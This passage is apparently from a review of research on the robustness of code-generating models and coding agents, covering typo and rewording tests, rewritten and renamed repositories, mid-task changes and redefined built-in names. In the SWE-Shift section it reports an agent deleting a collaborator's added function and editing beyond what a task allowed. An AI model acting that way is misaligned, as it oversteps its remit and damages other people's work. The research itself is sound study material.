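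Several details suggest that faulty perturbations account for at least part of the collapse. Romanou and colleagues describe a safeguard that keeps typos out of mathematical expressions, but no equivalent for code. They checked whether the changes preserved meaning, and 99.8% of the sampled prompts passed, but the check covered six multiple-choice benchmarks, not HumanEval. The default settings are also severe. Each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typos, and each character in a selected word has a 50% chance of changing, whereas ReCode altered 5% of letters and left code names alone. Scores on the original tasks are also low for models of this generation, given that Codex solved 28.8% in 2021, so the test format may have lowered scores even before the prompts were altered.

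A fairer test would apply the same changes only to the description, not the code. Until someone runs that test, the near-collapse is poor evidence of how these models handle a user's typing mistakes.

*Brittlebench* also tests stronger models, but only on multiple-choice questions that don't involve programming. The most harmful word-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Qwen models lost 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 7.5 at 32 billion. More capable models were not consistently more robust on these questions, but this is weak evidence about how they handle code.

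### Reasoning before writing a program

Step-by-step reasoning helped most models predict outputs, but Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that its effect on writing programs is less consistent. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, they compared prompts that asked for code only with prompts that asked for pseudocode, an informal outline of the solution, followed by code. They used 210 problems from MHPP, a set of hard Python exercises, and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose descriptions are longer and closer to everyday programming.

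| Model and benchmark, original prompts | pass@1, code only | pass@1, pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MHPP | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, MHPP | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, BigCodeBench | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, MHPP | 55.2% | 49.0% |

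Asking for pseudocode roughly halved CodeLlama's success and lowered the scores of both GPT-5 models, but it helped DeepSeek-Coder on the longer descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models already plan internally, so a compulsory outline only adds another chance for error, though they did not test this explanation. Across all models and settings, the difference between the two kinds of prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.705). These mixed results give no general reason to ask for pseudocode.

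Asking for pseudocode may help partly because it makes up for sparse instructions. When the researchers asked Qwen for code alone, adding a note that the description might contain typos or paraphrases raised its success rate from 26.2% to 32.4%, even though the tasks were unaltered. With the same note, asking for pseudocode gave 31.0%, so the small advantage of pseudocode disappeared.

Liu and colleagues analysed altered prompts only for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They changed the description but left the function's name and arguments intact. The table shows the average size of the relative change in success, counting gains as well as losses, so it measures instability.

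| Change to the description | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Inserted synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Changed word forms, such as "returned" for "returns" | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation into another language and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

Pseudocode made the models less stable when letters or word forms changed, but more stable under inserted synonyms and back-translation. One possible reason is that an outline restates the task in the model's own words, which helps when the meaning is clear but can carry a misreading into the code when it is not. In one MHPP scheduling task, random capitals alone led Qwen to plan a clock simulation instead of a priority queue, and its code changed accordingly.

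Liu and colleagues found that altered prompts could lengthen or shorten an outline, or split it between conflicting interpretations. These patterns were only weakly associated with whether the final program passed (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). All the effects in the table are far smaller than the 96% to 98% losses on HumanEval. The models, tasks and severity of the changes differ, but the comparison is consistent with the suspicion that damaged names in the code caused much of those losses.

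These two models have about 7 billion parameters each, so the results don't show how explicit reasoning affects the robustness of the strongest models. The closest evidence for a stronger model comes from multiple-choice questions, where Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Larger models in Java, C++ and JavaScript

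Most of these code-writing tests use Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode's changes and scores to Java, C++ and JavaScript. It also used much stricter tests than HumanEval, with an average of more than 700 per problem in each language. Unlike *Brittlebench*, it left the function names, variable names and types in each description unchanged.

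Success rates fell for all six models in all three languages, though the size of the drop varied with the language and the kind of change. In one JavaScript task, a single wrong letter in the function name (`grewtestCommonDivisor`) led the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model to switch from a correct algorithm to a faulty one.

Rabbi and colleagues report that larger models were in several cases less robust than smaller ones. They tested only two model families at two sizes, InCoder (1 and 6 billion parameters) and CodeGen-Multi (2 and 6 billion), both from 2022. The other two models, Magicoder (6.7 billion) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion), are newer but were tested at only one size each. The finding extends ReCode's mixed results to more languages, but does not show that greater size fails to improve robustness in current models.

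### Repairing prompts and training on altered examples

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore comments, which Lam and colleagues tried with three models predicting program outputs. When DeepSeek-V3 answered immediately, it scored 67.8% on the original LeetCode programs. False comments lowered its score to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, but that was still 10 points below its score without them.

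Another option is to repair the prompt first. Rabbi and colleagues had Magicoder rewrite altered descriptions before generating code. This helped only marginally with simple changes such as typos, and sometimes made results worse when the change involved word choice. A model that misunderstands a synonym may write that misunderstanding into the repaired description, and it then no longer has the original wording to correct it.

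Training can address the weakness in the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on instructions paired with good answers, adjusting its parameters to make each answer more probable given its instruction. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, altered the instructions in a set of about 30,000 examples but kept the original programs as the answers. The model thus learns to produce the same program when an instruction is misspelled or reworded.

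In one study, researchers fine-tuned open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions altered in nine ways, from typos to back-translation. They varied the share of altered examples and the amount of training data, producing 198 fine-tuned versions, which they tested on HumanEval and MBPP. Training on altered instructions usually reduced the relative drop in pass@1 on altered prompts by about 4% to 6%, and the models that had been least robust benefited most clearly. It also usually lowered pass@1 on unaltered prompts by about 1% to 3% compared with fine-tuning on the original instructions.

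If these figures are percentage points, the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy on unaltered tasks can nearly cancel out. Suppose a model solves 30% of unaltered tasks and 24% of reworded ones, a relative drop of 20%. If training reduces that drop to 15% but lowers success on unaltered tasks to 28%, the model solves 23.8% of reworded tasks (28% × 0.85), slightly fewer than before. For a model that starts at 60% and falls to 58%, the same reduction in relative drop raises success on reworded tasks from 48% to 49.3%.

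Stronger models may therefore gain more from this method, provided they have as much robustness to recover as weaker models and the method's drawbacks are no greater for them. Liu and colleagues did not test models large enough to show whether they do. Their test prompts also contained the same kinds of change as the training data, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of rewording.

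## Coding agents in rewritten and changing repositories

In the rewording tests above, a model gives a single answer. A coding agent has more chances to recover from a mistake, since it can search the project, run the code, read the error and try again, but an early mistake also affects every later step. How a model handles one altered prompt is therefore a poor guide to how an agent built on it will handle a whole repository of altered code.

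### Variation between identical runs

Agents' results also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setting ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a setting, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a researcher tested an agent only once before a perturbation and once after, the score could drop by several points from this variation alone.

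The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which then grow. In one task from Django, a web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

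To measure consistency, researchers use pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of m runs succeed, then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

In one scaffold, Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run but only 49.1% of tasks in all five runs. In a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, with 32 billion parameters, solved 34.4% in an average run and 15.5% in all five. The stronger agent was more consistent, but the scaffold may account for much of the gap, since Devstral-2 solved only 34.9% of tasks in the second scaffold.

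This randomness makes worst-case success harder to interpret, because an agent that fails one of five versions might also have failed one of five attempts at the original. Averaging over runs avoids that problem, but small effects take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent on the full benchmark, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

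Newer models also vary between runs, some more than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark based on web applications, the standard deviation over three runs was about six times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as for Claude Fable 5, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

### Rewriting a repository without changing its behaviour

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* to account for this randomness. They asked agents to fix the same bugs in original and rewritten versions of a repository. Their software makes 14 kinds of change to Python code. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or renaming a local variable. Others add clutter, such as a block that never runs. Two kinds copy a phrase or method name from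 the bug report into dead code, as a decoy for agents that search for those words.

The software draws each variant at random:

1. It picks three of the 14 kinds of change.
2. For each kind, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference fix edits.
3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the change is possible.

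The decoys have additional limits on the number of phrases and files, because without these limits agents often noticed the changes and restored the original code. The software never alters the test files. In a typical variant, the changes target about 7% of the source lines, not counting inserted code.

Rewriting code without changing its behaviour is harder in a repository than in a short function. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for numbers but reverses the order of two pieces of text. A rewritten loop that calls Python's built-in `iter` function can break if the file defines its own function of that name. Some programs inspect their own variables and methods, so adding code that never runs can change their behaviour. The software skips any place where it cannot establish that a change is safe.

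To check that the changes preserved the code's behavior, Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind of change everywhere possible in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant and discarded any variant whose results differed from the original's. Tests cannot rule out every difference, but these checks are much stronger than human ratings of whether two prompts mean the same thing.

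For each task, an agent ran 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. Repeating the original shows how often the agent fails without any perturbation. Using a new variant for each perturbed run gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs. With N variants and K runs on each,

variance of the estimated success rate = σ²/N + ν/(N × K)

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between variants, and ν measures the agent's randomness on a given variant. With 20 runs in total, the second term is ν/20 however they are divided. The first term is σ²/20 with 20 variants but σ²/4 with four variants run five times each.

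### Small losses and unstable rankings

The study tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), each in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds search, editing and planning tools and can delegate work to other agents. The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 17,280 runs.

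Agents succeeded less often on the rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, with drops of at most 6.7 points. Six of the drops were statistically significant. If rewriting had no effect, chance would produce about one significant result in 16, so the effect is probably real in some combinations. The evidence for any single combination is weaker. A method that makes fewer assumptions about the data has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any drop in the study.

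The rewritten code raised the cost of computation more consistently than it raised failures. Among runs that solved the task, cost rose in all eight SWE-bench Verified combinations, by as much as 23.0%. The number of steps grew by at most 9.9%, but agents also read more text at each step, which added to the cost. Success rates alone therefore understate the effect of the rewriting, since agents partly made up for the confusing code by doing more work.

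No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest loss of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the largest in OpenCode (5.2 points). In mini-SWE agent, Opus lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but in OpenCode it lost the least of the four on SWE-Bench Pro. The average loss across models was smaller in mini-SWE agent than in OpenCode, at 1.25 points compared with 1.65 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 compared with 3.65 on SWE-Bench Pro.

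The ranking of models by overall success hardly changed on rewritten code, but the ranking by robustness was unstable, perhaps partly because it depends on so few tasks. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, while MiniMax in OpenCode's success rate on one task from the plotting library seaborn rose by 55 points after the rewriting. A different sample of tasks could easily change the robustness ranking.

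Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, so that any drop in performance could be detected. This probably raised Opus's baseline, leaving its score more room to fall than to rise. The study also shows little about tasks that are difficult for Opus even in their original form.

Inspecting 20 runs by hand revealed some of the causes. Opus searched one repository for a word from the bug report, and the planted decoys misled it. When a test failed, Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to a piece of text that the rewriting had split in two, and submitted its incorrect fix. MiniMax checked the project's history, found that the latest update had introduced the odd code, and undid it. Undoing the rewrite is a sensible response, but such a run no longer tests how well the agent handles altered code, so the measured losses may be slightly too small.

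### Renamed repositories

Mahmud and colleagues left the names of files, classes and functions intact. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed these too in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their software sits between the agent and the repository and translates names in both directions, so the agent might see Django's `QuerySet` class as `LedgerSuite`. The researchers also reworded the bug report, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the fix. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified.

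| Model | Original | All changes | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 8.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | 25.4% |

The Gemini result is not directly comparable with the other three because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Among the other three models, the strongest model's performance fell the least, but its average input per task grew from about 1.0 million to 3.7 million tokens.

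Most of the loss came from the new names, which alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report had no effect on the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's success by 2.0 points, so these agents depended much less on the wording of the request than on the names in the code. More than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

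The losses may have occurred because the agents had memorized these popular projects, or because the replacement names are less informative. To distinguish these explanations, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that had appeared after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the changes, which suggests that memorization explains the losses. But if the model had lost the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could offset a loss that small.

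Losses can be larger in other kinds of work, such as finding security flaws. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success at this task fell from 63.3% to 36.8% when C and C++ projects were refactored in ways that real developers do. A larger computing budget did not close the gap.

### Test feedback in C-to-Rust translation

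Agents can run code and correct their mistakes, which may explain why most rewrites lower their performance so little. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* examined the effect of feedback on a simpler system that translates C into Rust. The model translates a file, and a compiler checks the result. A fuzzer then generates many inputs, runs the C and Rust versions on them, and compares the outputs. The system returns any errors to the model, which has up to five attempts.

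The benchmark has 50 C files, 30 of them from a company's internal automotive code that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, reached a pass@5 of 0.69 with a single attempt per run, 0.78 with one round of feedback and 0.79 with four. The researchers then altered the C code in 51 ways that preserved its behaviour. On average, this lowered pass@5 by about 0.01 without feedback and had almost no effect with feedback.

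Feedback thus offset the harm from the perturbations, which was small. The only change that stood out as harmful was moving blocks of code into separate functions. The altered versions could even help, because the system can check its own output and keep whichever version gives a working translation. This raised pass@5 by up to 9%.

Feedback also narrowed the gap between models. GPT-4o mini's pass@1 was about 50% higher than Phi-4's, a small open model, with one attempt each, but only 13% higher with feedback. The newer GPT-5 mini also gained most from the first round of feedback, although the researchers did not test it on perturbed code.

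These results may not carry over to agents that fix bugs. The translation system has a correct program to compare against, so its feedback is nearly complete. An agent repairing a repository has only the tests it can see or write, and it may misread them, as Kimi did when it blamed the split text.

### Changes during the task

In the studies above, the repository changes before the agent starts, and the agent can ignore the change without harm. Real projects also change while someone is working on them, and those changes often matter. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents on 120 such scenarios. In one, the agent is fixing how Astropy, an astronomy library, copies documentation between classes. Partway through, a maintainer puts a lock around the same code so only one process can use it at a time. A correct solution must fix the original bug and keep the lock.

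The agent first works normally for a set number of actions. The software then saves the conversation, files and tools, and resumes twice from that point, once with the change and once without it, so each altered run has a baseline with the same history. The change can occur at any of nine points in each scenario, from early to late.

Let C = 1 if the agent succeeds without the change and S = 1 if it succeeds with it, and let both be 0 otherwise. In simplified form,

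paired success rate = average of C × S

retention rate = (sum of C × S) / (sum of C)

Both scores give equal weight to each of 12 families of change, such as edits by a user, new requirements and outdated evidence. The published paired success rate also gives credit when an agent finishes the task before the change arrives. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 cases without the change and in 25 with it, including 18 of the original 60. Its paired success rate is 18% (18 of 100) and its retention rate is 30% (18 of 60).

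All 17 agents did worse after the change. The table shows eight of them.

| System | Success without change | Success with change | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.65% | 8.63% | 7.60% | 30.99% |
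| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.17% | 5.43% | 4.34% | 30.45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

These losses are far larger than those in rewritten repositories, but SWE-Shift tests whether an agent can detect a change and adapt to it, since the change can make a previously correct solution wrong. Meaning-preserving changes leave the same solutions correct.

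The altered runs also face stricter grading, which accounts for part of the drop. The agent must often inspect the current state between the change and its first edit, and again after its last edit. If it skips one of these checks, it can fail even when its program works. In one scikit-learn task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original tests but failed because it skipped a required check and edited more than the task allowed.

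Other failures were more serious. In a Django task, a collaborator added a function that other code could call. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests still passed after the deletion.

Every agent failed when its tools or session changed and when its evidence had gone out of date. In five of the systems, Huang and colleagues announced the change, let the agent read the current state, and removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these measures raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, to between 10.9% and 17.5%. Raising the token limit helped up to about 4 million tokens per continuation, but going from 4 to 16 million added less than 0.3 percentage points.

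### Capability and retention

More capable agents succeeded more often after a change. GPT-6 Astra did so about three times as often as Kimi-K2.6, but it retained a smaller share of its successes (30.20% versus 34.63%). Across the 17 systems, retention did not rise steadily with capability, though the two weakest had the lowest rates.

The agents' retention rates are hard to compare directly because each covers a different set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved many tasks that Kimi-K2.6 did not, and these may be harder to keep solving after a change. A fairer test would compare the two on tasks that both had solved.

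Chance also lowers retention. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would repeat only 80% of its successes in a second run, even if nothing changed. SWE-Shift ran each continuation once, so it cannot separate this effect from the effect of the change. In about 4.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with the change but failed without it, which shows that chance or an occasional helpful change affected some results. The 120 scenarios also come from only 23 repository snapshots, which limits how far the results generalize.

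Capability and retention were more closely linked in *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs in each condition. In the disturbed runs, a simulated user made a plausible but wrong edit to the code that the agent was working on. Retention is the percentage of tasks solved in most undisturbed runs that the model also solved in most disturbed runs. The two strongest models without the edit, Claude Opus 4.8 (85.2%) and GPT-5.5 (80.5%), retained 96.0% and 95.0% respectively. The weakest, Qwen3-Coder-480B (57.2%), retained 60.8%.

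The pattern was less clear for the models in between. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max solved similar shares of tasks without the edit (76.5% and 75.2%), but with it MiniMax dropped 13.8 points and Qwen only 4.8.

The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks differ. In SWE-Touch, the original goal and tests still apply, so an agent can succeed by finding and replacing the bad edit. SWE-Shift often requires the agent to keep someone else's change, follow a new requirement or obtain new evidence. The strongest agents may be better at defending a solution against interference than at revising it. Weaker agents have difficulty even defending it. Across all nine models in SWE-Touch, 63.3% of failed runs ended with the user's conflicting code still in place.

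## Familiar function names given new meanings

Renaming a function throughout a program changes how the code looks but not what it does. A tester can instead keep a familiar name and change its meaning. The prompt contains the new rule in full, so a careful reader could solve the task, but the program that a model has seen most often in training is now wrong. This can show whether the model follows the prompt or reproduces familiar code, which is hard to tell when both lead to the same program.

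Python allows this change because programmers can reassign even the names of its built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns the length of a list or a piece of text, and `print` displays a value. This line swaps them:

`len, print = print, len`

Suppose a model must then complete a function whose docstring is "Print the length of x". The correct code is now `len(print(x))`, where the inner call returns the length and the outer call displays it. The familiar `print(len(x))` crashes because the inner call displays x and returns `None`, and the outer call then tries to measure the length of `None`.

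This swap is artificial, but popular libraries redefine built-in names, and many languages let programmers define what `+` does for their own data types.

### The identifier-swap experiment

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 tasks from public Python functions on GitHub. For each function, they picked two of the built-in names it used and added a line at the top of the prompt that swapped their meanings. They then paired the original code, which the swap made incorrect, with a correct version in which the two names were exchanged.

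The models did not write any code in the main test. Instead, the researchers computed the probability that each model assigned to each version and scored the model by its loss:

loss = −ln [P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(familiar))]

A model with no preference has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a higher loss means a stronger preference for the wrong program. Every model always preferred the wrong program, so accuracy was zero and only the loss could show a difference between sizes. The table shows the correlation between size and loss, both on logarithmic scales. A positive correlation means that larger models did worse, which is called inverse scaling.

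| Model family | Main training material | Correlation of loss with size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text | 0.97 |
| OPT | Text | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT | Text, then instructions | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | Code in several languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | The same, then more Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | Text, then instructions | 0.01 |
| Codex | Text and code | −1.00 |

Codex's improvement appears perfectly correlated with size, but the researchers tested only two sizes, and any two different points give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The other families also have few sizes. GPT-3 has four, and if their losses were in random order, they would rise steadily with size one time in 24. Similar results in three families make chance less likely, although InstructGPT derives from GPT-3, so the two are not independent. The evidence for inverse scaling is fairly good for text models of that period and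 weak for code models.

Extra training did not reliably make models less likely to use the functions' familiar meanings. CodeGen-mono did worse than CodeGen-multi, the model it was based on, and InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 despite being trained to follow instructions.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues could not obtain probabilities from chat models, so they showed each model both programs and asked which was correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two early Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, with the more capable one doing better, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly in less than 4%.

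The original functions came from public projects, so some models may have seen them in training. The preference for the wrong program could therefore reflect memory of a particular function as well as a general habit. The test also compared only two fixed programs, and a model writing freely might have produced a third.

### Why a larger model can do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) draws on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and proposes an explanation. Models use both patterns from their training and information in the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on the training patterns, which hurts them when the prompt contradicts those patterns.

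Suppose a small model assigns the familiar program 4 times the probability of the correct one, and a larger model assigns it 20 times the probability. Their losses are ln 5, or about 1.6, and ln 21, or about 3.0. The larger model may be better at predicting ordinary Python, where the familiar program is almost always right. It does worse on the swap because it has learned the usual pattern more thoroughly but has not learned the exception, which is rare in training data.

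Redefine, one of the contest's winning tasks, isolates this conflict. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Human reviewers agreed with the intended answers on every example they checked, but the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest.

Such trends can reverse at larger scales. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, declined overall on four, and improved steadily on one.

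Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as answering with the usual value of π. Under this explanation, which they call speculative, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest models can ignore it. On several tasks, however, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

On Redefine, the task closest to the identifier swap, accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1 billion parameters to 44.1% at 540 billion when the prompt had no solved example. With one solved example, accuracy stayed between about 65% and 69% at every size. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, accuracy rose with size from 47.8% to 71.4%, partly because the smallest model did much worse than with the plain example.

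*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reused the contest's tasks to test Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. It varied the length of the models' reasoning rather than their size, and found that longer reasoning mostly improved performance or left it unchanged.

### Python that counts from one

The identifier-swap experiment compared ready-made programs. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had models write programs in ThonPy, a fictional language described as identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In ThonPy, `x[1]` is therefore the first item of the list `x`, rather than the second as in Python.

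Many programs never use an index, so they work in both Python and ThonPy. The table therefore covers only the 53 HumanEval tasks whose ordinary solutions fail in ThonPy. The scores are pass@1.

| Model | Python | ThonPy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 42.0 points | 50.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% | 43.8 points | 63.6% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.6% | 15.7% | 31.9 points | 67.0% |
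| PaLM 2 | 29.2% | 7.4% | 21.8 points | 74.7% |

Here the more capable models did better in ThonPy and kept a larger share of their original success rate, though they lost more points than the weakest model.

A model might fail because it cannot apply the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions about it, such as which list item a given number selects. When answering immediately, GPT-4 got 78.1% of them right, compared with 31.1% for Claude and 21.3% for GPT-3.5. The weaker models' poor programs may partly reflect a failure to understand the rule. GPT-4 could usually apply the rule in isolation, but its success rate still fell by half when it had to apply the rule while solving a larger problem.

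ThonPy may also be an easier change than the identifier swap. Its prompt explains the rule in words, and real languages such as MATLAB and R number items from 1, so the models had probably seen a similar convention in training.

### How often models revert to the familiar program

No one appears to have published a repeat of the identifier-swap test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models predict what a program does rather than write one.

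In the study of mutated programs described earlier, names and symbols kept their usual meanings, but a model relying on habit would again answer incorrectly. Yang and colleagues measured reversion, in which a model reads the mutated program but predicts the output of the original. For example, if a mutation turns `a + b` into `a - b` and the inputs are 5 and 2, an answer of 7 is a reversion, whereas 4 is just a mistake. The rates exclude true-or-false outputs because any wrong answer would match the original output.

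| Model | Reversion on mutated list functions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% |

Within the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, size made little consistent difference. Training to reason at length seems to have mattered more, since QwQ reverted far less often than the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size. The larger Qwen model gave wrong answers on 26.6% of the mutated functions, mostly because it reverted.

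On randomly generated programs, which had no familiar version to recall, every model reverted less than 10% of the time. The weaker models still made many mistakes on these programs, but their wrong answers rarely matched the other version's output. This supports the idea that models revert on common functions because those functions are familiar. Older models reverted more often on longer programs. For list functions of around 15 lines, the larger DeepSeek-Coder reverted 77% of the time.

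### New rules for familiar operators

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction, `*` meant division and `<` meant "greater than". In another, the rules kept the usual operations but represented them with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

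The second version is a control, since both versions require a model to look up each symbol's meaning, but only the swapped operators conflict with their usual meanings. The baseline prompt also contained a full set of rules, so the length of the instructions cannot explain the losses. The table shows accuracy on 162 short, human-written programs.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
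|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 77% | 8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 81% | 2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped meanings reduced performance more than new symbols did, which suggests that interference from the familiar meanings was a bigger problem than unfamiliarity. Most models could match the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could generally interpret the rules even when they failed to apply them.

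Reasoning step by step did little to help the older models with swapped meanings. It raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 29% to 77% with the usual meanings, but only from 4% to 8% with the swapped ones. Some models trained to reason also failed to follow the new rules reliably. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a second notation, which breaks each calculation into smaller steps, QwQ's accuracy with swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same in both notations.

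Even the strongest models often failed on much longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. GPT-5 mini scored 51%, 23% and 14%. A single mistake can make the final answer wrong, and the chance of making one grows with the number of operations. A model that interpreted each swapped operator correctly 99% of the time would complete 100 operations without a mistake only 37% of the time.

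### Swapped operators at different sizes

The comparison above includes few families at more than one size. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested more sizes on a simpler task. The models had to decide whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. For each valid program, the researchers made five faulty copies, each with a different error. The table shows accuracy on short programs written by people, when the models reasoned step by step.

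| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 94% | 76% | 54% |
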